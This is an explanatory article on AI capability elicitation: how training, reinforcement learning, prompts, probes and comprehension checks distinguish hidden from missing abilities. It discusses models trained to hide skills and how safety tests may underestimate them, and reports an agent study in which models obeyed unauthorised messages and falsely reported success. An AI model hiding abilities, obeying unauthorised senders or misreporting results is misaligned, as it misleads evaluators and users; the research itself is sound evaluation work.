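Further training can bring out abilities that no known prompt does. To measure how well this works, researchers need models whose true ability they know. Greenblatt and colleagues used models with about seven billion parameters. These models normally did badly on four tasks, but the researchers knew they could do much better. The tasks were writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining the mistake in a piece of code, and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions.

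For the three tasks with long answers, training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU, where each answer is a single letter, took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written answer is more informative than a letter and harder to memorise. A letter chosen from four options carries at most two bits of information, while a program shows the model what kind of work to produce.

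The recovered ability also extended beyond the training examples. Training on one area of mathematics recovered performance in the others, and training on either programs or mathematics helped with both. On MMLU, the results varied by subject. Training on examples from a subject where the ability had not been hidden recovered much less of it.

Training sometimes failed to bring out an ability that the models certainly had. Examples written by a weaker model, Llama 7B, raised performance above Llama 7B's own level but often left it far below what the trained model could do, no matter how many examples were used. On the code explanations, training on good reference answers also left a large gap, probably because the models couldn't imitate those answers well. Training on examples closer in style to the models' own best work closed the gap.

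Greenblatt and colleagues also tried training the models without examples, using only a reward for right answers. This recovered most of the ability on programs and code explanations when the models' visible answers were good enough to begin with. It worked less well on mathematics, where the visible answers were so poor that there was little correct work to reward. The same problem would arise with a model that almost never gives a right answer in a strange format.

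Because of these failures, a low score after training is strong evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the same training method has worked on comparable models known to have it. Greenblatt and colleagues apply this point to Anthropic's 2024 safety tests of Claude 3, in which Anthropic trained the model on examples from an earlier version of Claude. If that version was weaker, the tests could have underestimated Claude 3, just as training on Llama's examples held back the models in the study.

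Abilities hidden by a question's form may behave differently from the deliberately hidden skills in the study. The study's models had been trained specifically on those skills, which may have kept the skills unusually easy to bring out. On the other hand, teaching a model an unfamiliar layout should usually be easier than undoing a deliberate attempt to hide a skill.

### Does training reveal an ability or create one?

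If a model's score rises after training, the training may have revealed an ability or created one. Both cases can produce the same before-and-after scores. Researchers have used three kinds of evidence to tell them apart, and the first is how little training the improvement required.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains why one example can have a large effect. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reasonably reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". If eight interpretations of such questions are equally likely to the model, a worked answer that fits only one of them removes three bits of uncertainty ($\log_2 8 = 3$) without teaching the model to add.

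They also define a measure of how much a model learns from training that it can apply to new questions. Let $\ell_i$ be the surprisal of the $i$-th correct answer just before the model trains on it, and let $L$ be the average surprisal of correct answers to new questions after training on $n$ examples. The excess description length is

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - nL$$

Suppose two models both start at 6 bits per answer and end at 1 bit (the numbers are invented). The first drops to 1 bit after a single example. Over ten examples its total is 6 + 9 × 1 = 15 bits, so its excess description length is 15 − 10 = 5 bits. The second improves steadily over 1,000 examples, averaging 3.5 bits, so its excess description length is 3,500 − 1,000 = 2,500 bits. Both models improved by the same amount, but the second needed 500 times as much information from its examples. The first was probably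 finding out what kind of answer was expected, while the second was learning the ability itself.

*Bits That Count* reports that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, across tasks that include arithmetic, science questions and multi-step reasoning. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits how many parameters training can change, instead of limiting the data. Adjusting only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement that full training produces, and adjusting thousands or tens of thousands recovered 95%. So few parameters can't store much chemistry or mathematics, which suggests that the model already had the knowledge before training.

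They can store a format, though, so part of the improvement may come from learning the format. Donoway and colleagues warn that a model learns the format of the answers quickly and the ability more slowly, so they recommend measuring surprisal only on the answer itself. If an early jump disappears under this measure, it came from the format.

A model can learn something new from a small amount of information. For example, a model that can already add and double could learn from one or two examples that an invented symbol means "add, then double". The rule is new, but it takes little information to convey because the model already has the parts. Whether to call this revealing an ability or creating one is partly a choice of words.

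The second kind of evidence is transfer to problems that the training didn't cover. Training on mathematics improved the programs that Greenblatt's models wrote, and the mathematics examples couldn't have taught them programming. Transfer is weaker evidence when the training is long, because long training could also teach a general skill that helps with many problems. The evidence is strongest when the examples are few and can't contain the answers, as when history questions teach a notation before a chemistry test. Good dynamic assessment works the same way, and so would giving models equal practice before comparing them, if the practice taught only the format.

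### Does reinforcement learning add skills?

The third kind of evidence is whether the model already gave some right answers over many attempts before training. Researchers use it mainly in a dispute about reinforcement learning, which can reward a right answer only after the model has produced one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* describes a 2025 finding by Yue and colleagues that reinforcement learning raised the chance of getting a right answer within a few attempts but lowered the chance of getting one within many. Two invented problems illustrate how that can happen.

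| | First problem, one attempt | Second problem, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, at least one success in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 5% | 12.5% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model scores much higher on an ordinary benchmark, but it can solve no new problems and can no longer solve one that the original could. On this view, reinforcement learning makes a model more reliably produce good answers it could already give, without adding new ones.

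*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues the opposite. Its experiments used invented calculating systems, such as one where letters stand for digits in base 7. Models trained only on single operations, then attempted problems that chained two to five of them. After training, a model could solve 22.6% of the problems it had failed in all 128 earlier attempts. The paper counts a problem as solvable if the model succeeds on at least one attempt in eight, and the average success rate on the newly solvable problems was about 60%.

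This happens because the probabilities of success at each step multiply. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes five steps with probability $0.3^5$, or about 0.24%. If practice raises each step to 70%, the probability rises to $0.7^5$, or about 17%. Improving the individual steps can therefore make a nearly impossible problem solvable.

But a model with a 0.24% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 128 attempts about 27% of the time, and in 2,000 attempts about 99% of the time. Some of the "new" abilities might therefore have appeared with more attempts. The scoring also required an exact match with a boxed answer, and the models began training with rewards near zero. Some of the improvement could come from practice with the boxed format, which accounted for most of the gain in Lyu's multiple-choice tests.

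The training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had mastered, though this mostly didn't happen to the Qwen models. An evaluator who trains a model to bring out one ability may suppress another, so a failure after training shouldn't count against the original model.

Two other papers from 2026 found that practising skills separately is not always enough. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compared training on separate skills with training on tasks that combine them, and concluded that separate practice did not teach models to combine the skills. It used some of the same models as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, so the different result is probably due to the tasks. A longer problem in the calculating systems repeats the kind of operation the model practised, while a chain of different skills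 also requires the model to switch between them.

Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that whether reinforcement learning adds skills depends on what the model can already do. In tests on three small models, some versions that could reliably perform every part of a problem still failed to improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training and so were never rewarded. After a modest amount of direct teaching on combined problems, they occasionally succeeded, and reinforcement learning then improved them a lot.

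If a model fails in many attempts before training and succeeds after a long course of it, that is fair evidence that the training created a new ability. A few successes beforehand suggest that the training made an existing ability more reliable. When the question is in a strange format, the evaluator should also test the model before training with the question in plain wording, because it may have failed only because it couldn't read the notation.

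### Maximum performance and ordinary performance

Safety evaluators want to know the most that a system could do. If they miss a dangerous ability, a developer may release the system without adequate protection, and a user may later find a prompt that reveals it. The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models should use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise the risk of underestimating a model. Their testing should match the effort that people misusing the model could realistically make, as well as the tools and surrounding software expected in normal use. The methods listed in the code include prompt engineering, more computation, tools and further training.

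In the same year, the UK's AI Security Institute published a protocol for elicitation experiments, which treats the choice of method as something to test. The January 2026 draft on automated benchmark evaluations from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is more general. It begins with the purpose of the evaluation, then covers running the test and reporting the results. How hard evaluators should try for a high score depends on that purpose.

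For a safety evaluator, it often doesn't matter whether training revealed a dangerous ability or created it, because the danger is the same if an attacker could afford the same training. The distinction does affect the attacker's costs. Almost anyone can bring out an ability that needs only one example, but far fewer people can afford a large training run.

A buyer usually wants to know how a system will perform in ordinary use. Suppose a model answers 40% of a hospital's questions correctly with the staff's usual prompts, 70% with a carefully written prompt and 85% after further training. If the hospital can build the careful prompt into its software but can't train the model, it should expect about 70%. The 85% matters to a safety evaluator if outsiders can train the model, as they can when a developer publishes its parameters. OpenAI's advice to use tests that match the settings in its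 products suits a buyer of those products, but a buyer who plans to use a plain interface should look at a score from one.

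## How can an evaluator tell a misunderstood question from a missing ability?

When a better prompt or some training raises a model's score, the evaluator knows that something limited the earlier score, but not always what. To find the cause, the evaluator needs to compare conditions that differ in only one respect.

### Easy and hard questions in two forms

A simple design uses two sets of questions, each written in both a familiar and an unfamiliar form. The target questions test the ability of interest. The easy questions have the same layout, vocabulary and answer format as the target questions but require almost no ability, such as asking the colour of corn after stating that corn is yellow. Here are invented results for a chemistry test in a made-up notation.

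| Questions | Familiar form | Unfamiliar form |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 60% |
| Target | 70% | 40% |

The notation cuts the easy score to 60/98 of its original value, or about 61%. If the notation is a separate hurdle, it should cut the target score in the same proportion:

$$0.70 \times \frac{0.60}{0.98} \approx 0.43$$

The target score actually fell to 40%, so the notation alone accounts for about 27 of the 30 lost points. The other three could be chance, because a score of 40% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the target score had fallen to 10%, the notation alone could not explain the loss, and the system would seem to have extra trouble reading the notation and doing chemistry at the same time.

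The multiplication assumes that the system is as likely to get past the notation on a target question as on an easy one, whether or not it could solve the question. This assumption fails if the target questions are longer. If they contain twice as many unfamiliar terms and the system has to read them all, its chance of getting past the notation is about 0.61 squared, or 0.37, and the predicted score falls to 26%. An evaluator who had not matched the questions for length would mistake the lower score for a difficulty in combining the two tasks. If each question has four options, allowing for lucky guesses in all the scores raises the original prediction from 43% to 47%.

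*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* tested this kind of multiplication, although its obstacles were not strange notations. The study planted four kinds of hazard around the tasks of agents, which are models that use software tools, first singly and then together. If each hazard had caused failures independently, the average success rate with all four would have been 21.4%. The actual rate was 31.3%, and all 16 models did better than independence predicted. The hazards probably often spoiled the same tasks, and a task spoiled by several hazards still counts as one failure. Yet 18.9% of the types of failure detected with all four hazards had not appeared with any single one. Overlap raises the combined score and interaction between hazards lowers it, so a score that matches the prediction could also result from the two effects cancelling out.

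The crossed design is most informative when the score on easy questions stays high. If it stays at 98% in the new form, the system can read simple questions in the notation and answer them in the required format. If it falls to zero, the target score in that form is not evidence of how well the system knows chemistry. If it falls somewhere in between, an evaluator can estimate how much the form lowers scores over the whole test, but can't tell which part of the form is responsible or why the system failed a particular question.

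### Checking what the system understood

The evaluator can also ask a much simpler question to check whether the system understood the original one. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) does this for tasks that change a familiar rule, such as arithmetic in base 9, which has no digit 9. A model that gets a sum wrong may be bad at base 9, or it may have ignored the instruction and worked in base 10. The paper therefore also asks the model for the next whole number after a given one.

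The check works only if the two rules give different answers. The number after 28 is 30 in base 9 and 29 in base 10, so the answer shows which base the model is using. The number after 24 is 25 in both, so asking for it would be useless.

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) gave a model a new order of operations in which addition and subtraction come before multiplication and division, so that 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 rather than 14. The model's written reasoning followed the ordinary order instead, and the paper takes this as evidence that models recite what they have memorised. To help clarify why the model failed, an evaluator could ask it, before it calculates, which operation comes first under the new rule. A model that answers "addition" and then calculates 14 has understood the rule but not applied it, while one that answers "multiplication" never adopted the rule.

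A system can also restate the question or define its terms, but it might just copy phrases from the prompt. Having the system convert the question into a familiar form is a stricter check, because a person or a program can compare the conversion with the original. The evaluator then supplies a correct conversion and tests the system again.

| The system's own conversion | Score with a correct conversion supplied | Most likely explanation |
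|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Rises to the familiar-form score | It could not read the form |
| Right | Rises to the familiar-form score | It could read the form, but not while solving the problem |
| Right or wrong | Stays low | It lacks the ability, or another obstacle remains |

### Supplying the earlier steps

*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* applies the same idea to tasks with many steps. The researchers divided ten tasks involving images or video into 46 smaller ones and drew a diagram showing which depended on which. They tested models on the smaller tasks with no answers to the prerequisites in the prompt, with correct answers, and with wrong answers. They call a model's success rate its natural capability when the prompt contains no answers, its intrinsic capability when the answers are correct, and its resilience capability when they are wrong.

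The share of failures that correct prerequisites remove is

$$\frac{\text{intrinsic} - \text{natural}}{1 - \text{natural}}$$

The table gives averages for 12 models, on the smaller tasks that had prerequisites.

| Kind of task | Natural | Intrinsic | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.59 | 0.80 | About half |
| Spatial | 0.56 | 0.67 | 25% |
| Temporal | 0.46 | 0.61 | 28% |
| Cognitive | 0.41 | 0.72 | 54% |

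Without help, the models scored lowest on cognitive tasks, which involve reasoning. When they were given correct prerequisites, their scores on these tasks were the second highest. More than half of the apparent reasoning failures came from earlier mistakes, such as misreading the picture. Most spatial and temporal failures remained even with correct prerequisites, so they are better evidence of missing abilities.

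However, measuring intrinsic capability depends on the diagram including every prerequisite. If the researchers overlooked one, a model that fails at it will seem to lack the final ability. Supplying answers can also leave too little of the task to test. If the task is to add up dice, for example, a model that receives the number on each die only has to add the numbers.

Wrong prerequisite answers made all 12 models worse at perception and spatial tasks, but ten of the models did better on cognitive tasks with wrong answers than with none. A wrong answer may still show the model which steps to consider. In one long planning task, wrong information eventually helped about as much as correct information. An evaluator who supplies a translation of a strange notation should therefore also try a wrong translation of similar length. If both raise the score equally, the meaning of the notation was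 probably not the obstacle. The study's comparison was imperfect because some correct answers came with markings on the image, while the wrong ones were only text.

Supplying the most helpful prerequisite gave 84% of the gain from supplying them all, but that prerequisite was rarely the one the models did worst on. In one example with six prerequisites, supplying the second alone raised final accuracy from 27% to 65%, although models had more trouble with the fifth. So if a system is bad at defining the terms in a question and even worse at reading its layout, the terms may still be what caused the wrong answer. The evaluator has to supply the definitions and an explanation of the layout separately to find out which one corrects the answer.

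### Repeating the attempt

A system that always fails a question may have a different problem from one that fails it occasionally. The study of agents measured this difference by counting the tasks solved at least once in four attempts (the ceiling) and the tasks solved every time (the floor). Its 618 tasks took place in simulated apps for email, payments and similar uses. The hazards included messages from people with no authority to change the task, such as a friend suggesting a password other than the one the user chose, and an error message that left it unclear whether an action had gone through.

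| GPT-5.6 Sol | No hazards | All hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 92.5% | 29.5% |
| Ceiling | 96.1% | 44.0% |
| Floor (approximate) | 87% | 17% |

The gap between ceiling and floor grew from 9 to 27 points, so the model became less consistent. But the ceiling also fell by 52 points, which means the model now failed all four attempts at many tasks it could do before.

Sol had shown that it could do nearly all of these tasks, so the fall in the ceiling is not good evidence of lost ability. When the unauthorised message was the only hazard and Sol read it, the model did what the sender asked instead of the assigned task and reported success 68.5% of the time. Repeating a question can't separate consistent misunderstanding from missing ability, because a system fails every attempt in both cases. But if a system sometimes solves a problem that is hard to guess, it must have understood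 the question at least on those occasions.

A narrow gap between ceiling and floor doesn't always mean a model is reliable. Qwen3.5 122B was the weakest of the models given four attempts, and its gap shrank from 57 to 31 points when the hazards were present. Its floor was already close to zero, so the gap shrank because the number of tasks it solved at least once fell.

The study also recorded whether the agent encountered each hazard. On average, agents obeyed the unauthorised message in 37% of all runs with every hazard present, but in 46% of the runs where they had read it. An agent that chooses which messages to open may pass a test because it never opened the one that made the test difficult.

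### Looking inside the model

All these methods depend on what a system does. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for factual knowledge that models hold but don't express. They asked three open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, about 1,700 questions each, such as who wrote a book or manufactured a product. For every question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the true one if it had not appeared. A probe trained on other questions then used the model's internal state to rate each candidate answer.

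One study measures a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer gets the higher rating. One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, which is a bus, although BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B's candidates included two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs. Rating each answer by the model's probability of writing it ranked three of the eight pairs correctly. Rating each by the model's probability of saying it was true, when asked, ranked five correctly. A probe, which is a classifier trained on the model's internal activations, ranked all eight correctly.

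Across the models and types of fact, the probe detected on average 40% more knowledge, in relative terms, than the best measure based on output probabilities. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe scored the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Repeated sampling can therefore miss information that a model contains.

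Like the classifier that He and colleagues trained on grammar, the probe may find information that the model never uses. Training the probe on separate questions stops it from learning the test answers, but doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds.

Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to choose among the sampled answers, which raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when they added the missing correct answers to the candidates, but that requires already knowing the answers. The models could apparently distinguish some correct answers that they could not recall. This supports a claim about what information the models contain, but it doesn't show that they can answer the questions.

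An evaluator can find some hidden knowledge without a probe by letting the model reason before it answers. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro have encoded 95% to 98% of the facts it tested. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts when they answered directly, but only 11% to 12% when they could reason first. Recall also depended on how well known the fact was and on the direction of the question, so a model can fail to recall a fact it has encoded because of the direction in which it is asked.

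### A worked case

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, lists of premises, each with a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions did, and the rest differed from a valid conclusion by one change of meaning, such as an added "not". The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

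Reversing the order of YES and NO in the instructions changed nothing, so the model was not just choosing the first option. Villuri and colleagues then examined the difference between the log probabilities of the two answers:

$$m = \log P(\text{YES}) - \log P(\text{NO})$$

The model answers YES whenever $m$ is above zero, and here $m was always above zero. But in a random pair of one valid and one invalid conclusion, the valid one had the higher $m$ about 89% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For example, if a valid conclusion scored 4 and an invalid one scored 2, the model would answer YES to both, but a cut-off of 3 would separate them.

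The researchers chose a cut-off using 29 of the 30 logical structures in the test, applied it to the remaining one, and repeated this for every structure. Accuracy rose to 81.0%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect (81.4%), mainly because it shifted $m$ so that about half of its values fell below zero. Most of the failure therefore came from a bias towards YES when the model turned its evaluation into an answer.

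A probe did better still, ranking 96% of such pairs correctly. But a probe ranked 82% correctly even when the model saw the conclusions without their premises, so many of the invalid conclusions must have been implausible in themselves, and the 96% can't be taken as a measure of the model's logical ability. The best evidence that the model used the premises comes from invalid conclusions that kept the same words but swapped their roles, as in "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". For these, the probe ranking was correct 59% of the time without the premises and 92% with them, though there were only 46 such conclusions.

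The same model also answered YES to every question about where an ant would end up after four to six moves on a grid. The wrong endpoints were the true endpoints of other paths, so they contained no clues. Here $m$ ranked 54% of pairs correctly and the probe 58%, both close to chance. The model had probably not worked out the answer, so the method does not find hidden ability everywhere. The model might still work out the answer if it could write down the position after each move.

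Other failures in the study had other causes. An 8-billion-parameter model gave 113 replies out of 1,200 that contained neither YES nor NO. A 4-billion-parameter model did well with YES and NO, but when it had to answer B for valid and A for invalid, one version of the prompt almost perfectly reversed its ranking of the conclusions. The model could still tell valid conclusions from invalid ones, but it had attached them to the wrong letters, so changing the cut-off could not fix the problem.

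A useful control would be conclusions that repeat or contradict a premise. If Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to those too, the evaluator would know that the bias appears even when the logic is trivial.

Qwen3-0.6B's one-word answers did not distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones, but its output probabilities did. A cut-off on those probabilities, chosen using other problems, classified 81% correctly. Some of that success came from the plausibility of the conclusions, so the 81% does not measure deduction alone. The result applies to artificial problems in English. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 93% without any correction and did not have the same bias.

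### What to report

For readers to judge a statement like this, the evaluator should disclose:

- the exact claim under test, and whether the evaluator chose it before seeing the results;
- the model version, complete prompts, chat template, reasoning setting and length limit;
- the scoring rule, the share of replies it could read, and the score expected from guessing;
- the scores for easy and target questions in both forms, with the number of questions and the uncertainty;
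- the results of any comprehension checks, and exactly what help the evaluator supplied, including any wrong information used as a control;
- the number of attempts, and the share of questions the system solved every time, sometimes and never;
- how many prompts or cut-offs the evaluator tried, and how the chosen one did on questions that played no part in choosing it;
- for a probe, its training data, and how well the text alone and the model's output probabilities do on the same questions.

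The evaluator should also publish the replies themselves where possible. Lyu could estimate how much of a reported gain came from boxed answers because the stored replies were available to rescore.
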